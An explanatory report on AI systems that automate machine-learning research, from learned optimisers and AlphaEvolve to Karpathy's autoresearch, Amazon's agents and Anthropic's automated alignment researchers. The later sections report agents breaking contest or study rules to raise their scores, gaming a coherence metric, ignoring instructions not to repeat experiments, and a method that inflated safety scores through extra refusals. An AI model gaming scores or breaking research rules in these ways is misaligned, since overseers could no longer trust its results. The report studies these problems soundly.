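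Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models and found that Lion's performance depended heavily on the training conditions. It did badly when each step used few examples, because noise in the gradient easily flips a sign. With larger batches and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start, it beat AdamW on a model with 124 million parameters. On a model with 720 million, it fell behind even with large batches. Both studies cover only language models, so Lion's advantage on images may well still hold.

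People designed Muon, the optimiser that has done most to displace AdamW in large language models. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the whole update together, whereas AdamW and Lion handle each weight separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first serious challenger to AdamW and lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 comparisons on equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language models when the measure was training time.

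The search that found Lion would have had trouble reaching anything like Muon. Chen and colleagues write that their list of functions lacked those needed for advanced second-order methods such as Shampoo, which people designed in 2018. Wen and colleagues trace Muon partly to Shampoo. The people who chose the functions for Lion's search had thus excluded the direction in which optimisers later improved most.

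### DiscoRL, a rule learned from many agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting in an environment and receiving rewards. The agent has a policy, which gives the probability of each action, and usually makes predictions that help it learn, such as how much reward an action will lead to. AlphaZero's designers chose what its network should predict and wrote the loss function themselves.

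In DiscoRL, a system that Oh, Kemaev and colleagues described in *Nature* (2025), a neural network defines the loss in place of a human designer. This meta-network receives the agent's predictions and rewards, and its output sets the loss for both the policy and the predictions. The agent also makes extra predictions with no assigned meaning, so the meta-network had to discover what these should predict as well as how the agent should learn from them. An earlier system, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had the same two aims. It learned its rule from simple tasks such as grid worlds, and the rule also worked on Atari video games.

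Training has an inner and an outer loop. With one agent and one step of learning, they look like this:

θ′ = θ − α₁ ∇L_φ(θ)

φ′ = φ + α₂ ∇J(θ′)

In the inner loop, the agent changes its parameters θ to reduce the loss L, which depends on the meta-network's parameters φ. J measures how well the agent performs after this change. The outer loop calculates how a small change in φ would have affected J, and moves φ in the direction that would have increased J. α₁ and α₂ are step sizes. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so the first agents learn by a random rule. Sharing one meta-network across a large population of agents, each in its own environment, favours rules that work in many environments.

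The first rule, Disco57, came from agents playing the 57 Atari games in a standard benchmark. A second, Disco103, came from agents playing those games and two collections with more variety, ProcGen and DMLab-30. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat the best existing rules on some benchmarks and was competitive on others.

A good score on the Atari games is weaker evidence for Disco57 than it would be for a human-designed rule, because Disco57 was discovered using those same games. The tests on unseen environments, in which the researchers kept the rule fixed and used it to train new agents, are more convincing. They tested Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). The rules performed well even though the agents' observations and actions were very different from those in the environments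 used for discovery. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than the agents used to discover them.

People supplied the environments, which seem to matter a great deal. The rule improved as Oh and colleagues used more environments, and more varied and complex ones. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) applied the same method to 16 environments made from random neural networks instead of games designed by people. The resulting rule did worse on most games than DQN, a well-known algorithm designed by people. The experiment was small and produced only one learned rule, and longer training might have helped, so it is weak evidence about how much of DiscoRL's success depended on human-designed games.

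### Formulas and network weights

Because Lion is only a few lines long, people could work out why it behaves as it does and change it. They saw that its uniform steps call for a smaller learning rate, and they could remove its second constant to test how much it helped. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a successor, RLion, whose designers thought Lion's sudden jump from −1 to +1 might stop some models from settling, so they replaced it with a smooth curve based on the arctangent. People can also recognise the same idea in other algorithms. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports that another evolutionary search arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept parts of Adam that Lion had dropped.

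DiscoRL's rule is a set of network weights. Google DeepMind has published Disco103 and the code, so anyone can use it. Because nobody can tell from the weights why the rule works, researchers have to study it by experiment, as others did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. When Oh and colleagues examined the extra predictions, they found information about what would happen a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how uncertain the agent would be about its actions.

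Even a simple question about such a rule can take many experiments to answer. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a human-designed rule, in tasks where several agents must adapt to each other. The two behaved differently, and the researchers used 432 training runs to check whether poorly chosen settings were the reason. Tuning the settings made almost no difference to Disco103, so they concluded that its behaviour came from the rule itself. They still could not identify which part of the rule was responsible, which would be possible with a formula.

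Agents trained with DiscoRL's rule do well in environments that were not used to discover it, so DiscoRL may give other programs a lot of insight, although those agents learn nothing about how to design a rule. A better test of whether it gives people insight would be to add its predictions about rewards and uncertainty to a human-written rule and see whether agents then learn faster in new games.

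There are reasons to accept a rule that people cannot read. Oh and colleagues argue that a network can represent a more flexible rule than an equation can. Chen and colleagues took the opposite view in 2023, partly because optimisers stored in networks had rarely worked on models much larger than those used to train them. DiscoRL's success with larger agents weakens that argument, at least for reinforcement learning. Direct comparisons have been scarce, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

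A program can be hard to understand even when it is written as code. AutoML-Zero's best program was disorganized, and many of its instructions did nothing. Real and colleagues looked for pieces of code that kept appearing in separate runs, removed them to see whether accuracy fell, and inserted them into simpler programs to see whether it rose.

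## Language models that rewrite training code

AutoML-Zero changed its programs at random, so the four instructions that learn a straight-line relationship had to appear by chance. A language model can write all four at once, because its training data contains many textbooks and programs that include them. Several recent systems therefore keep the cycle of proposing, testing and selecting, but use a language model to write each new candidate.

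A language model that rewrites training code can try any change that can be written in code, because it isn't restricted to a list of permitted functions as the search for Lion was. In practice, it mostly proposes the kinds of change that people have already published. This avoids many useless trials but makes the search depend on human knowledge.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model is asked to improve the code for a small image classifier. The model adds layers and replaces the Adam optimiser with AdamW, on the grounds that AdamW is generally the better choice. That claim comes from years of human experiments, and the search has not yet tested it.

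### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system for improving programs whose quality a computer can measure. The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluation function, which runs a candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. It draws one program from a database to improve, along with some others as inspiration.
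2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has supplied, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model writes its changes as pairs of passages, one to find in the code and one to put in its place.
4. Evaluators run the changed program and score it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

AlphaEvolve's database determines which programs appear in later prompts. Its selection method draws on two older techniques that stop the descendants of one good program from taking over, as they could in AutoML-Zero. One keeps the best program of each of many types, and the other evolves several populations separately.

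Evaluating one candidate can take up to about 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can run easy tests on each program first and move to harder ones only if the program does well. The 2025 version used two language models, a fast one for producing many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better ones. It needed thousands of proposals, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system with smaller models, had needed millions.

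AlphaEvolve's best-known result came from rewriting a training procedure. The starting program used Adam to search for ways to multiply two matrices with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve replaced Adam with AdamW, added random noise and introduced a penalty that pushed the answers towards whole and half numbers. Most of the techniques were already familiar. The new procedure found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, which follows from an algorithm Volker Strassen published in 1969, needed 49.

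Novikov and colleagues also tested how much parts of the system mattered. Results on the matrix problem got worse when they removed the database, removed the problem-specific background from the prompt, or used only a small language model. Removing the background comes close to measuring the guidance the system received, and it shows that this guidance helped. However, the test used mathematical problems, so it doesn't show how much the same guidance would help in machine learning. For some matrix sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

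### What AlphaEvolve has done for Google

Google has used AlphaEvolve on the software and chips that train and run its own models.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result |
|---|---|
| How to divide up large matrix multiplications when training Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster on average, and 1% less training time for Gemini |
| Low-level code for attention in one widely used transformer | 32% faster |
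| The rule that assigns jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| A circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed unnecessary bits |

The first result is the clearest case of a language model speeding up its own training. A chip can't hold a large matrix whole, so a program has to cut it into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrix. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses the size. Novikov and colleagues collected the matrix shapes that Google's engineers used, gave half to the search and kept half for testing. The new rule beat one that experts had designed. Finding it took days of automated work in place of several months of engineering. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published at the same time, gives the engineering time as weeks.

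The chip result is less impressive, because another design tool found the same improvement independently at a later stage.

The data-centre rule is a formula short enough for people to learn from:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here, c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score. In an invented example, suppose a job would use half the free processor capacity and half the free memory on machine A, but 10% of the processor capacity and 80% of the memory on machine B. A scores −3 and B scores about −9, so the job goes to A. On B, it would have used most of the free memory and left processors that few other jobs could use. The formula favors machines where the job would leave spare room and use similar shares of processor capacity and memory, a principle an engineer could try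 in another scheduler. Google preferred this formula to a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

People still defined each problem narrowly. In the matrix work, they chose which code to improve and decided to score it by speed. They let AlphaEvolve change only the tile sizes, so that it could not make the results incorrect. Experts also checked that the final attention code was correct for every possible input.

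Setting up such a problem can take longer than solving it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months finding out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports a similar experience using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search greatly improved the starting program's score, but building the evaluation took a lot of work, the scores were noisy, and the gains on test data were smaller than the search had suggested.

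AlphaEvolve has since become a regular tool for designing Google's chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The same update reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers while improving the model's quality. This gain is far larger than the 1% for Gemini, but the update doesn't describe how well people had tuned Klarna's model beforehand.

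### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, described a much simpler system called autoresearch. A single agent edits one training script of about 630 lines, following instructions a person wrote in plain English. The agent can't change the code that measures the result, and the system has no database of competing programs.

The agent edits the training script, trains a small language model for five minutes and checks its score, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. If the score improves, the agent keeps the edit and builds the next one on it. Otherwise, it undoes the edit. According to Garry's List, this score allows fair comparisons between very different designs, and the agent can complete about 100 experiments overnight.

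Karpathy tried the method on nanochat, his own small language model, which he thought he had already tuned well. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that in two days the agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model and found about 20 that helped. The improvements added up and also worked on a 24-layer model. Together they cut the time to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours, or about 11%.

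Most of the changes were tuning, such as better constants for AdamW and a better schedule for weight decay, so critics said that Karpathy had reinvented AutoML. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, quotes Karpathy's reply that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, learn from its experiments and use the internet. The agent could indeed do much more than the controller that designed NASNet, but it used little of that freedom because it mostly adjusted constants. To find out how much the language model adds, someone could give an ordinary tuning program the same 700 trials on the same script.

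On a later benchmark task based on months of human research, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Claude Code (Anthropic's) and autoresearch also mostly tuned hyperparameters and recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made, according to backlist's *NanoGPT-Bench*, a news listing.

The rule of keeping only changes that help immediately may be part of the reason. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a similar loop and notes that the rule forces the agent to search greedily, one improvement at a time. If an idea needs three changes before it helps, the agent will discard the first. AlphaEvolve can keep a weaker program in its database and return to it.

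Random variation can also make useless changes look like improvements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 680 of 700 changes have no effect and luck makes 1% of those look like improvements. The agent would keep about seven useless changes. Each lucky score also becomes the one to beat, so a later change that helps may look like a failure. *AutoLR* (2026), which describes a research loop for a commercial recommendation system, calls this the "KEEP ratchet" and warns that it can create apparent progress that doesn't last. Karpathy's test on the larger model was a good check against this.

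### Borrowing ideas from other people

In a second round, Karpathy told his agent to look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The time to match GPT-2 fell again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. This time the agent added new components as well as tuning old ones. Two that helped were smear, which mixes some information from the previous word into each word, and backout, an extra connection between layers. Both came from people, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists them among the contest's improvements, with estimated savings of 1.5 and 2 seconds.

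The AI company Prime Intellect studied this kind of borrowing on a larger scale. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code competed in a part of the same contest where entrants may change only the optimiser and related settings. The aim is to reach a target score in as few training steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 training runs. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry, which took 2,990.

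Its winning entry relied heavily on methods that other contestants had recently published, including a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon. Claude Code found Contra-Muon only because it stopped working and, when people restarted it, downloaded the latest public entries. People intervened about 100 times in all, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or spending too long on one method.

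In one round, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent could then improve on the baseline. This suggests that the agents' success depended on other people's recent ideas. The result is weaker evidence that the agents had no good ideas of their own, because they sometimes tested a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate, so they may have rejected methods that would have worked. Prime Intellect calls the experiments rough and considers the results a lower bound on what agents could do in May 2026. Anthropic and the research group Epoch AI have tested more directly how agents perform without human ideas.

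The agents also kept adding components and rarely checked whether older ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove parts one at a time and retune some settings, the record improved by about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human entry.

### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Nanochat trains in a couple of hours and has one clear score. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon engineers used Karpathy's method on book recommendations, where a single experiment could take 19 hours. The project lasted twelve weeks, including an early period of manual work, and covered more than 220 experiments on two systems.

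The first system gives each book a list of 128 numbers, so that books with similar lists are likely to appeal to the same customers. To score it, engineers take a book that a customer bought, find the six books with the most similar lists, and check whether the customer's next purchase is among them. The score is the percentage of cases in which it is. Engineers had spent four weeks reaching 3.79%.

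| Who made the changes | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers | 3.79% |
| One agent, changing only settings and architecture | 3.73% |
| One agent, rewriting the whole training script | 4.17% |
| The same, with a second agent to fix bugs before each run | 5.48% |
| The same, with a third agent to suggest a new direction when progress stalls | 6.90% |

The method in the second row is close to ordinary AutoML and did no better than the engineers. Freedom to rewrite the code helped, but the biggest gains came after people had divided the work among several agents. The runs happened one after another and later ones used earlier findings, so the effect of each change is less clear than it looks in the table, as Chandran and colleagues acknowledge. The 6.90% is from the best of 11 days of customer purchases. The average over those days was 6.18%, still 1.63 times the engineers' score.

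The third agent, the Criticizer, made its most useful suggestion after five experiments had brought little progress. It attributed the problem to the input rather than the model, and recommended that the main agent describe more explicitly which books customers bought together. Within three experiments, the score rose from 5.48% to 5.98%. This technique, like most of those behind the final result, has a long history in recommendation research, but the agents worked out which ones suited Amazon's data.

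The agents also found a problem that nobody had asked them to solve. The engineers' system used purchase records, so it ignored the 83% of books with no recorded link to another purchase. During an unrelated experiment, the main agent noticed the gap and wrote a method that places those books by their text. Khuat and colleagues expected problem formulation to be the stage that would need people the longest, but here an agent changed the problem. It could do so because people had included statistics about the data in its instructions. Chandran and colleagues believe that without those statistics it would have kept improving results for the other 17% indefinitely.

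### Where the Amazon engineers had to step in

The second system sorts books into broad groups, then into smaller and smaller ones. Its main score is

coherence = 0.5L₁ + 0.3L₂ + 0.2L₃,

where L₁, L₂ and L₃ measure how similar the books in a group are at the first three levels. In the first phase, an agent working alone raised coherence from the engineers' 0.348 to 0.691. People then changed the direction of the research several times, and the best result was 0.735.

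| Phase | Who changed the direction | Best coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Engineers | 0.348 |
| 1: Architecture | Agent | 0.691 |
| 2: More data, and a check on whether groups share a genre | People | 0.692 |
| 3: Using only the content of the books | People | 0.633 |
| 4: Using both content and customer behaviour | People | 0.735 |

Chandran and colleagues conclude that agents work well within an approach but need outside help to change it. The table only partly supports this. Nearly 90% of the total gain came in the first phase, and one of the changes of direction made by humans made the score worse, though this was partly due to the new genre requirement.

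The first phase may look better than it was, because one of the agent's main changes was to increase the number of available groups. With more and smaller groups, the books in each become more alike, which can raise the score without making the groups more useful. In the extreme, a group containing a single book is perfectly coherent but useless for browsing. The engineers had to limit the number of levels and add a measure of whether the groups were usable. The agent never questioned the score, even after the engineers explained what it was for.

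The agent also repeated its mistakes. Its instructions included a warning that training for 100 passes through the data caused overfitting and should not be tried again, but it tried this at least six more times. In another run, 11 experiments in a row failed because the evaluation program ran out of time, and the agent continued until a person stepped in. The engineers could tolerate such waste on the second system, where an experiment took less than an hour. On the first, 18% of experiments failed for technical reasons, and each one could cost hundreds of dollars.

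The engineers did learn something from the agent's failures. They wanted groups that were coherent, matched by genre and large enough to browse, but more than 150 experiments produced no design that met all three targets. They concluded that the targets conflicted and wrote a separate program to adjust the groups afterwards. This is the kind of lesson Khuat and colleagues hoped for. But the agent repeats itself and gets stuck on small changes, so its failures can't prove that no design would meet all three targets.

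Chandran and colleagues estimate that the agents saved about eight weeks of engineering. That figure is hard to trust because it includes time the agents spent on failed and repeated experiments. The scores also come from past data, and trials with real customers were still under way. *AutoLR* offers some evidence that such gains can carry over to real use. At the company it describes, nine reviews of changes from a similar loop reported improvements with real users, though engineers had chosen which changes to launch.

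### The OpenRSI Index

These projects had different starting points, so their gains are hard to compare. An 11% gain on a well-tuned script may be a greater achievement than doubling the score of a neglected one. The OpenRSI Index, a benchmark led by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and an Amazon research group, gives every agent the same human recipe for training a model and scores how far the agent improves on it. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems could help build better AI systems. The agents can experiment as they like, but a fixed program checks the results.

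A preview from September 2026 describes three sample tasks, each much larger than Karpathy's experiment.

| Task | What the agent works on | Processor-hours per run |
|---|---|---|
| Marin-Scaling-Ladder | An optimiser for training language models | 18,432 |
| Qwen-122B-RL-Merge | Reinforcement learning for a large language model, in five subject areas | 20,864 |
| GPIC Leaderboard | An image generator trained on 10 million pictures | 5,815 |

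In the first task, the agent has to beat AdamH, a human-designed variant of the Adam optimiser, on six models with 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. Training the smallest takes about 18 processor-hours and the largest about 2,900. The range of sizes matters because an optimiser's advantage can disappear on larger language models, as Lion's did.

The preview gives no scores for any agent. Repeating a task often enough to rule out luck will be expensive, since one run of the optimiser task would cost around $55,000 at about $3 per processor-hour. OpenRSI is looking for sponsors to provide computing. The scores will measure only what an agent adds to the human recipe. OpenRSI would have to start the same agent from a cruder recipe, with the same budget, to find out how much the human recipe contributes.

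## Anthropic's automated researchers with and without human ideas

An experimenter can measure how much a research agent depends on human ideas by giving an idea to some agents and withholding it from others. Anthropic, the company that makes the language model Claude, published two studies in 2026 that come close to doing this. In both, Claude agents invented and tested training methods for alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the April study, the agents made much more progress when researchers started each one in a different direction. An experienced researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results in the August study.

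### Learning from a weaker teacher

People train today's models partly by judging their answers, which will become harder if models know more than their judges. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small version of this problem, with a weak language model in place of the human judge. The weak model labels training examples, many of them incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from these labels. The goal is a training method that makes the strong model nearly as accurate as it would have been with correct labels.

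In the main task, each example was a pair of chatbot replies and the label marked the better one. The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so a training run took less than two hours. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − T) / (C − T)

T is the teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher's labels, and C is the student's accuracy after learning from correct labels. Suppose T is 60% and C is 80%. If a method raises S to 65%, it recovers 5 of the 20 points between T and C, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is only as accurate as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as accurate as if it had learned from correct labels.

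Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. In the invented example, a PGR of 0.23 would give the student 64.6% accuracy, and 0.97 would give it 79.4%. Each agent had its own workspace and the code for the earlier methods, and the agents shared their findings through a forum. They cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

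These results do not compare human inventiveness with Claude's, because the people tuned existing methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents also had more time, since two people working eight-hour days for seven days put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, so they chose methods using the same test data that produced the 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set a validation set in practice.

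### A method people can follow

Some of the agents' methods are simple. One that reached a PGR of 0.68 works like this:

1. Sort the training examples by how confident the teacher was in each label.
2. Train the student on the more confident half, going through it twice.
3. Continue training the same student on all the examples, going through them three times at half the learning rate.

A teacher better than guessing is usually right more often when it is confident, so the student starts with the confident labels, which are mostly correct. Smaller steps afterwards let it learn from the remaining examples without their many errors undoing what it has learned. One of the methods people had tuned already used only confident labels, so the agent's main addition was to return to the full data. An engineer with any set of unreliable labels could try this, so it may be an insight as well as a solution.

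Wen and colleagues do not report how this method did on other tasks, but they tried two others on judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The most successful method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still doubled the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the strong model's guesses before any training, which are much less accurate for code.

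The researchers also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong about each kind of example and corrects the labels to match. It had scored 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it gained only 0.5 points, within the range of noise. The method depends on the strong model having clear preferences of its own, and on Anthropic's data these were too weak. The researchers suspect that drawing out those preferences in a better way would help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the announcement of the study, describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method. But 0.78 is well short of the best score, 0.97, so the best method may still be untested at that scale.

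### Nine agents, nine directions

The 0.97 came from a team in which each agent received its own short, deliberately vague research direction. For example, one agent might start with tools for examining a model's internal activity, and another with changing how much each training example counts. A second team of nine agents received no directions and made slower progress. Anthropic says it finished with almost triple the human baseline, which means a little below 0.69.

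The human guidance therefore added about 0.3, which is more than the 0.23 people had reached by tuning methods themselves. It consisted of a few words to each agent. However, there was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck.

Anthropic's researchers supplied the directions, though they do not say whether Claude helped write them. People also chose the problem and the measure, built the datasets, and removed patterns that would have given the answers away. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, overlooks this work when he calls proposing directions the only meaningful role a human played in the research, in his newsletter *Import AI 454* (Clark, 2026).

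Wen and colleagues think the directions helped by keeping the agents' ideas varied. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering or self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They then measured the spread of ideas by their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of ideas in family i. If all the ideas belong to one family, H is 0 bits. If they are evenly divided among four, it is 2 bits. The undirected agents soon crowded into a few families, self-training above all, and the directed agents remained more spread out.

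More detailed guidance seems to have hurt the agents' performance. In development trials, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and agents that worked from it did much worse. Too many of the ideas were versions of self-training, and others sounded convincing but failed in practice. A fixed workflow, with set steps from proposal to full training run, also lowered performance. Agents without one often tested an idea's main assumption with a small experiment before starting a full run. These trials were preliminary, and the researchers did not repeat them at full scale.

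### Ten kinds of misbehaviour

For the August study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. Teams of five agents looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, inventing facts and revealing private information. Three to five public benchmarks measured each kind. On each benchmark, a method's score was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed:

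closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of its gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the results on the n benchmarks, which is the nth root of their product. A method that closes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks gets 0.34, while an ordinary average would give it 0.47. If a method makes no improvement on just one of the benchmarks, its overall score is zero.

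Four other Claude agents first surveyed the published research. The five researchers on each team then repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours, or until progress stopped:

1. An agent reads the survey, its notes on its own earlier attempts and a leaderboard of the whole team's results.
2. It searches the web, ranks a few possible methods and writes a short paper describing its first choice.
3. Monitoring programs check the code against the rules and against the paper. The rules forbid training on benchmark data or on text written by Claude or any larger model.
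4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the result and posts it for the other agents to see.

The best methods closed from 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest result for giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs and the highest for exploiting a flawed measure of success. The top method for each task also improved on the untrained model on all ten held-out benchmarks, one per task. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores by breaking the rules, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

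The training that produced these improvements also made the small models worse at following instructions on all ten tasks, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. The rules disqualified methods that damaged general abilities, but the check could not detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. In its revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) says that the methods "largely" preserve capability, a qualifier missing from the original abstract.

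The last gains on the leaderboard may also have achieved little. An independent test used another model to invent conversations that might provoke misbehaviour, and rated the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On following instructions hidden in data, a mid-ranked method also gained nearly as much as the winner.

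Anthropic got a better result on a large model this time. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 found about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on such conversations. The released version of Opus 4.8 had closed 72% after Anthropic's full training. The comparison favours Sonnet 5 because it could try one dataset after another on the same kind of test that produced the final score.

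### Ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the problems. The research team turned each idea into code, trained the model three times and scored it.

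| Misbehaviour | Gap closed by agents' best method | Gap closed by best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flawed measure of success | 96% | 0% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Following instructions hidden in data | 79% | 15% |
| Answering harmful requests in disguise | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Seeking power | 41% | 23% |
| Giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs | 26% | 12% |

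The table's scores for human ideas do not account for damage to other abilities. If they did, the best human idea on power seeking would score zero. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

The agents won on all seven problems, but the contest was unequal. The human researchers submitted their ideas without ever seeing a result, while an agent could see which benchmark had failed and fix its method on the next attempt. Scores were geometric means, so a method that improved two benchmarks and slightly worsened a third scored zero. The lack of feedback may be why none of the researchers' nine ideas on social bias and flawed measures scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues mention both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

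Anthropic's announcement makes the difference look larger than it was. For deception, it compares the average for the best method from each of the agents' long searches (85%) with the average for all six human ideas, good and bad (20%). The best human idea closed 68% of the gap without any trial runs, which is impressive for eight hours' work.

### Thirty runs with a human idea and thirty without

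The researchers then used the same ideas as guidance. In 30 new runs, they gave the agents a human idea in full and told them to carry it out faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if something else was clearly better after a fair trial. In another 30 runs, on the same problems and with the same models, the agents received no human idea. Both groups improved at a similar rate and reached similar scores.

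This experiment avoids the main weakness of the contest because the agents could test a human idea and repair it. It also comes very close to the definition of guidance received, since the two groups had the same budget and differed in one input. By that measure, an experienced researcher's idea gave these agents roughly no benefit. The experiment could still have missed a small benefit or a benefit on particular problems. Power seeking, for example, had only one run with a human idea and one without.

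A further test, on disguised harmful requests, had the same result. It compared seven teams with no human idea, seven in which all five agents shared one idea, and seven in which each agent had a different one. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference was within the margin of error. Human ideas also gave no clear early benefit, unlike Auto-sklearn's stored pipelines.

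Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it measures only the value of one extra idea to an agent that already has the literature. Every run began with a survey of human research, so even the agents without a human idea had read hundreds of human ideas, or at least summaries of them, and Claude had learned from many more in training.

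The agents relied on that literature heavily. Of their methods for reducing a model's tendency to give in to users' beliefs, 98% trained the model on its own better answers, which builds on a technique people published in 2023. Of their methods for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, a standard method that trains a model to favour one answer over another. In a small test on the first problem, without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the gap and agents without it closed 20.7%. This is only a hint that the survey helped, because each figure comes from one run and repeated runs varied by more than the difference between them.

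Deception shows why an extra idea might add so little. The best human proposal and the agents' winning method both train the model to give the same answer when someone pressures it to lie as it gave in neutral circumstances. The two papers also cite some of the same earlier work. An agent given the human idea would therefore have learned little that it could not find for itself.

People also supplied the benchmarks, and the researchers tested what happened when agents had fewer of them. One team worked on hidden instructions with a single benchmark. Its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but did not carry over to the other two in the set, closing 2.0% of the gap on one and making the model 11.9% worse on the other. These agents therefore benefited far more from human judgement about what to measure than from human ideas about how to improve it.

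Another experiment, on a model with 32 billion parameters, supports the same conclusion. Agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour at once, under a rule that the model must not refuse more harmless requests than before. The best method that obeyed this rule scored 21.6 out of 100, while one that broke it scored 48.0, mainly by making the model refuse more. If people had not anticipated this side effect, the search would have selected a less useful model because of its higher safety score.

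### Why directions helped in April but not in August

In April, giving each agent a few vague words raised the team's score by about 0.3, but in August whole research proposals made no difference. Chance may explain part of this contrast, since the April result comes from comparing only two teams and the August result from comparing sixty runs.

The kind of help also differed. In April, the nine agents received directions on where to look but came up with their own ideas, so the directions mainly kept them from all doing the same thing. Specific proposals do this less well. In the August test, the variety of methods started at 1.9 bits for teams given five different ideas, compared with 1.5 for teams sharing one idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4 bits, with almost all agents working on one kind of method.

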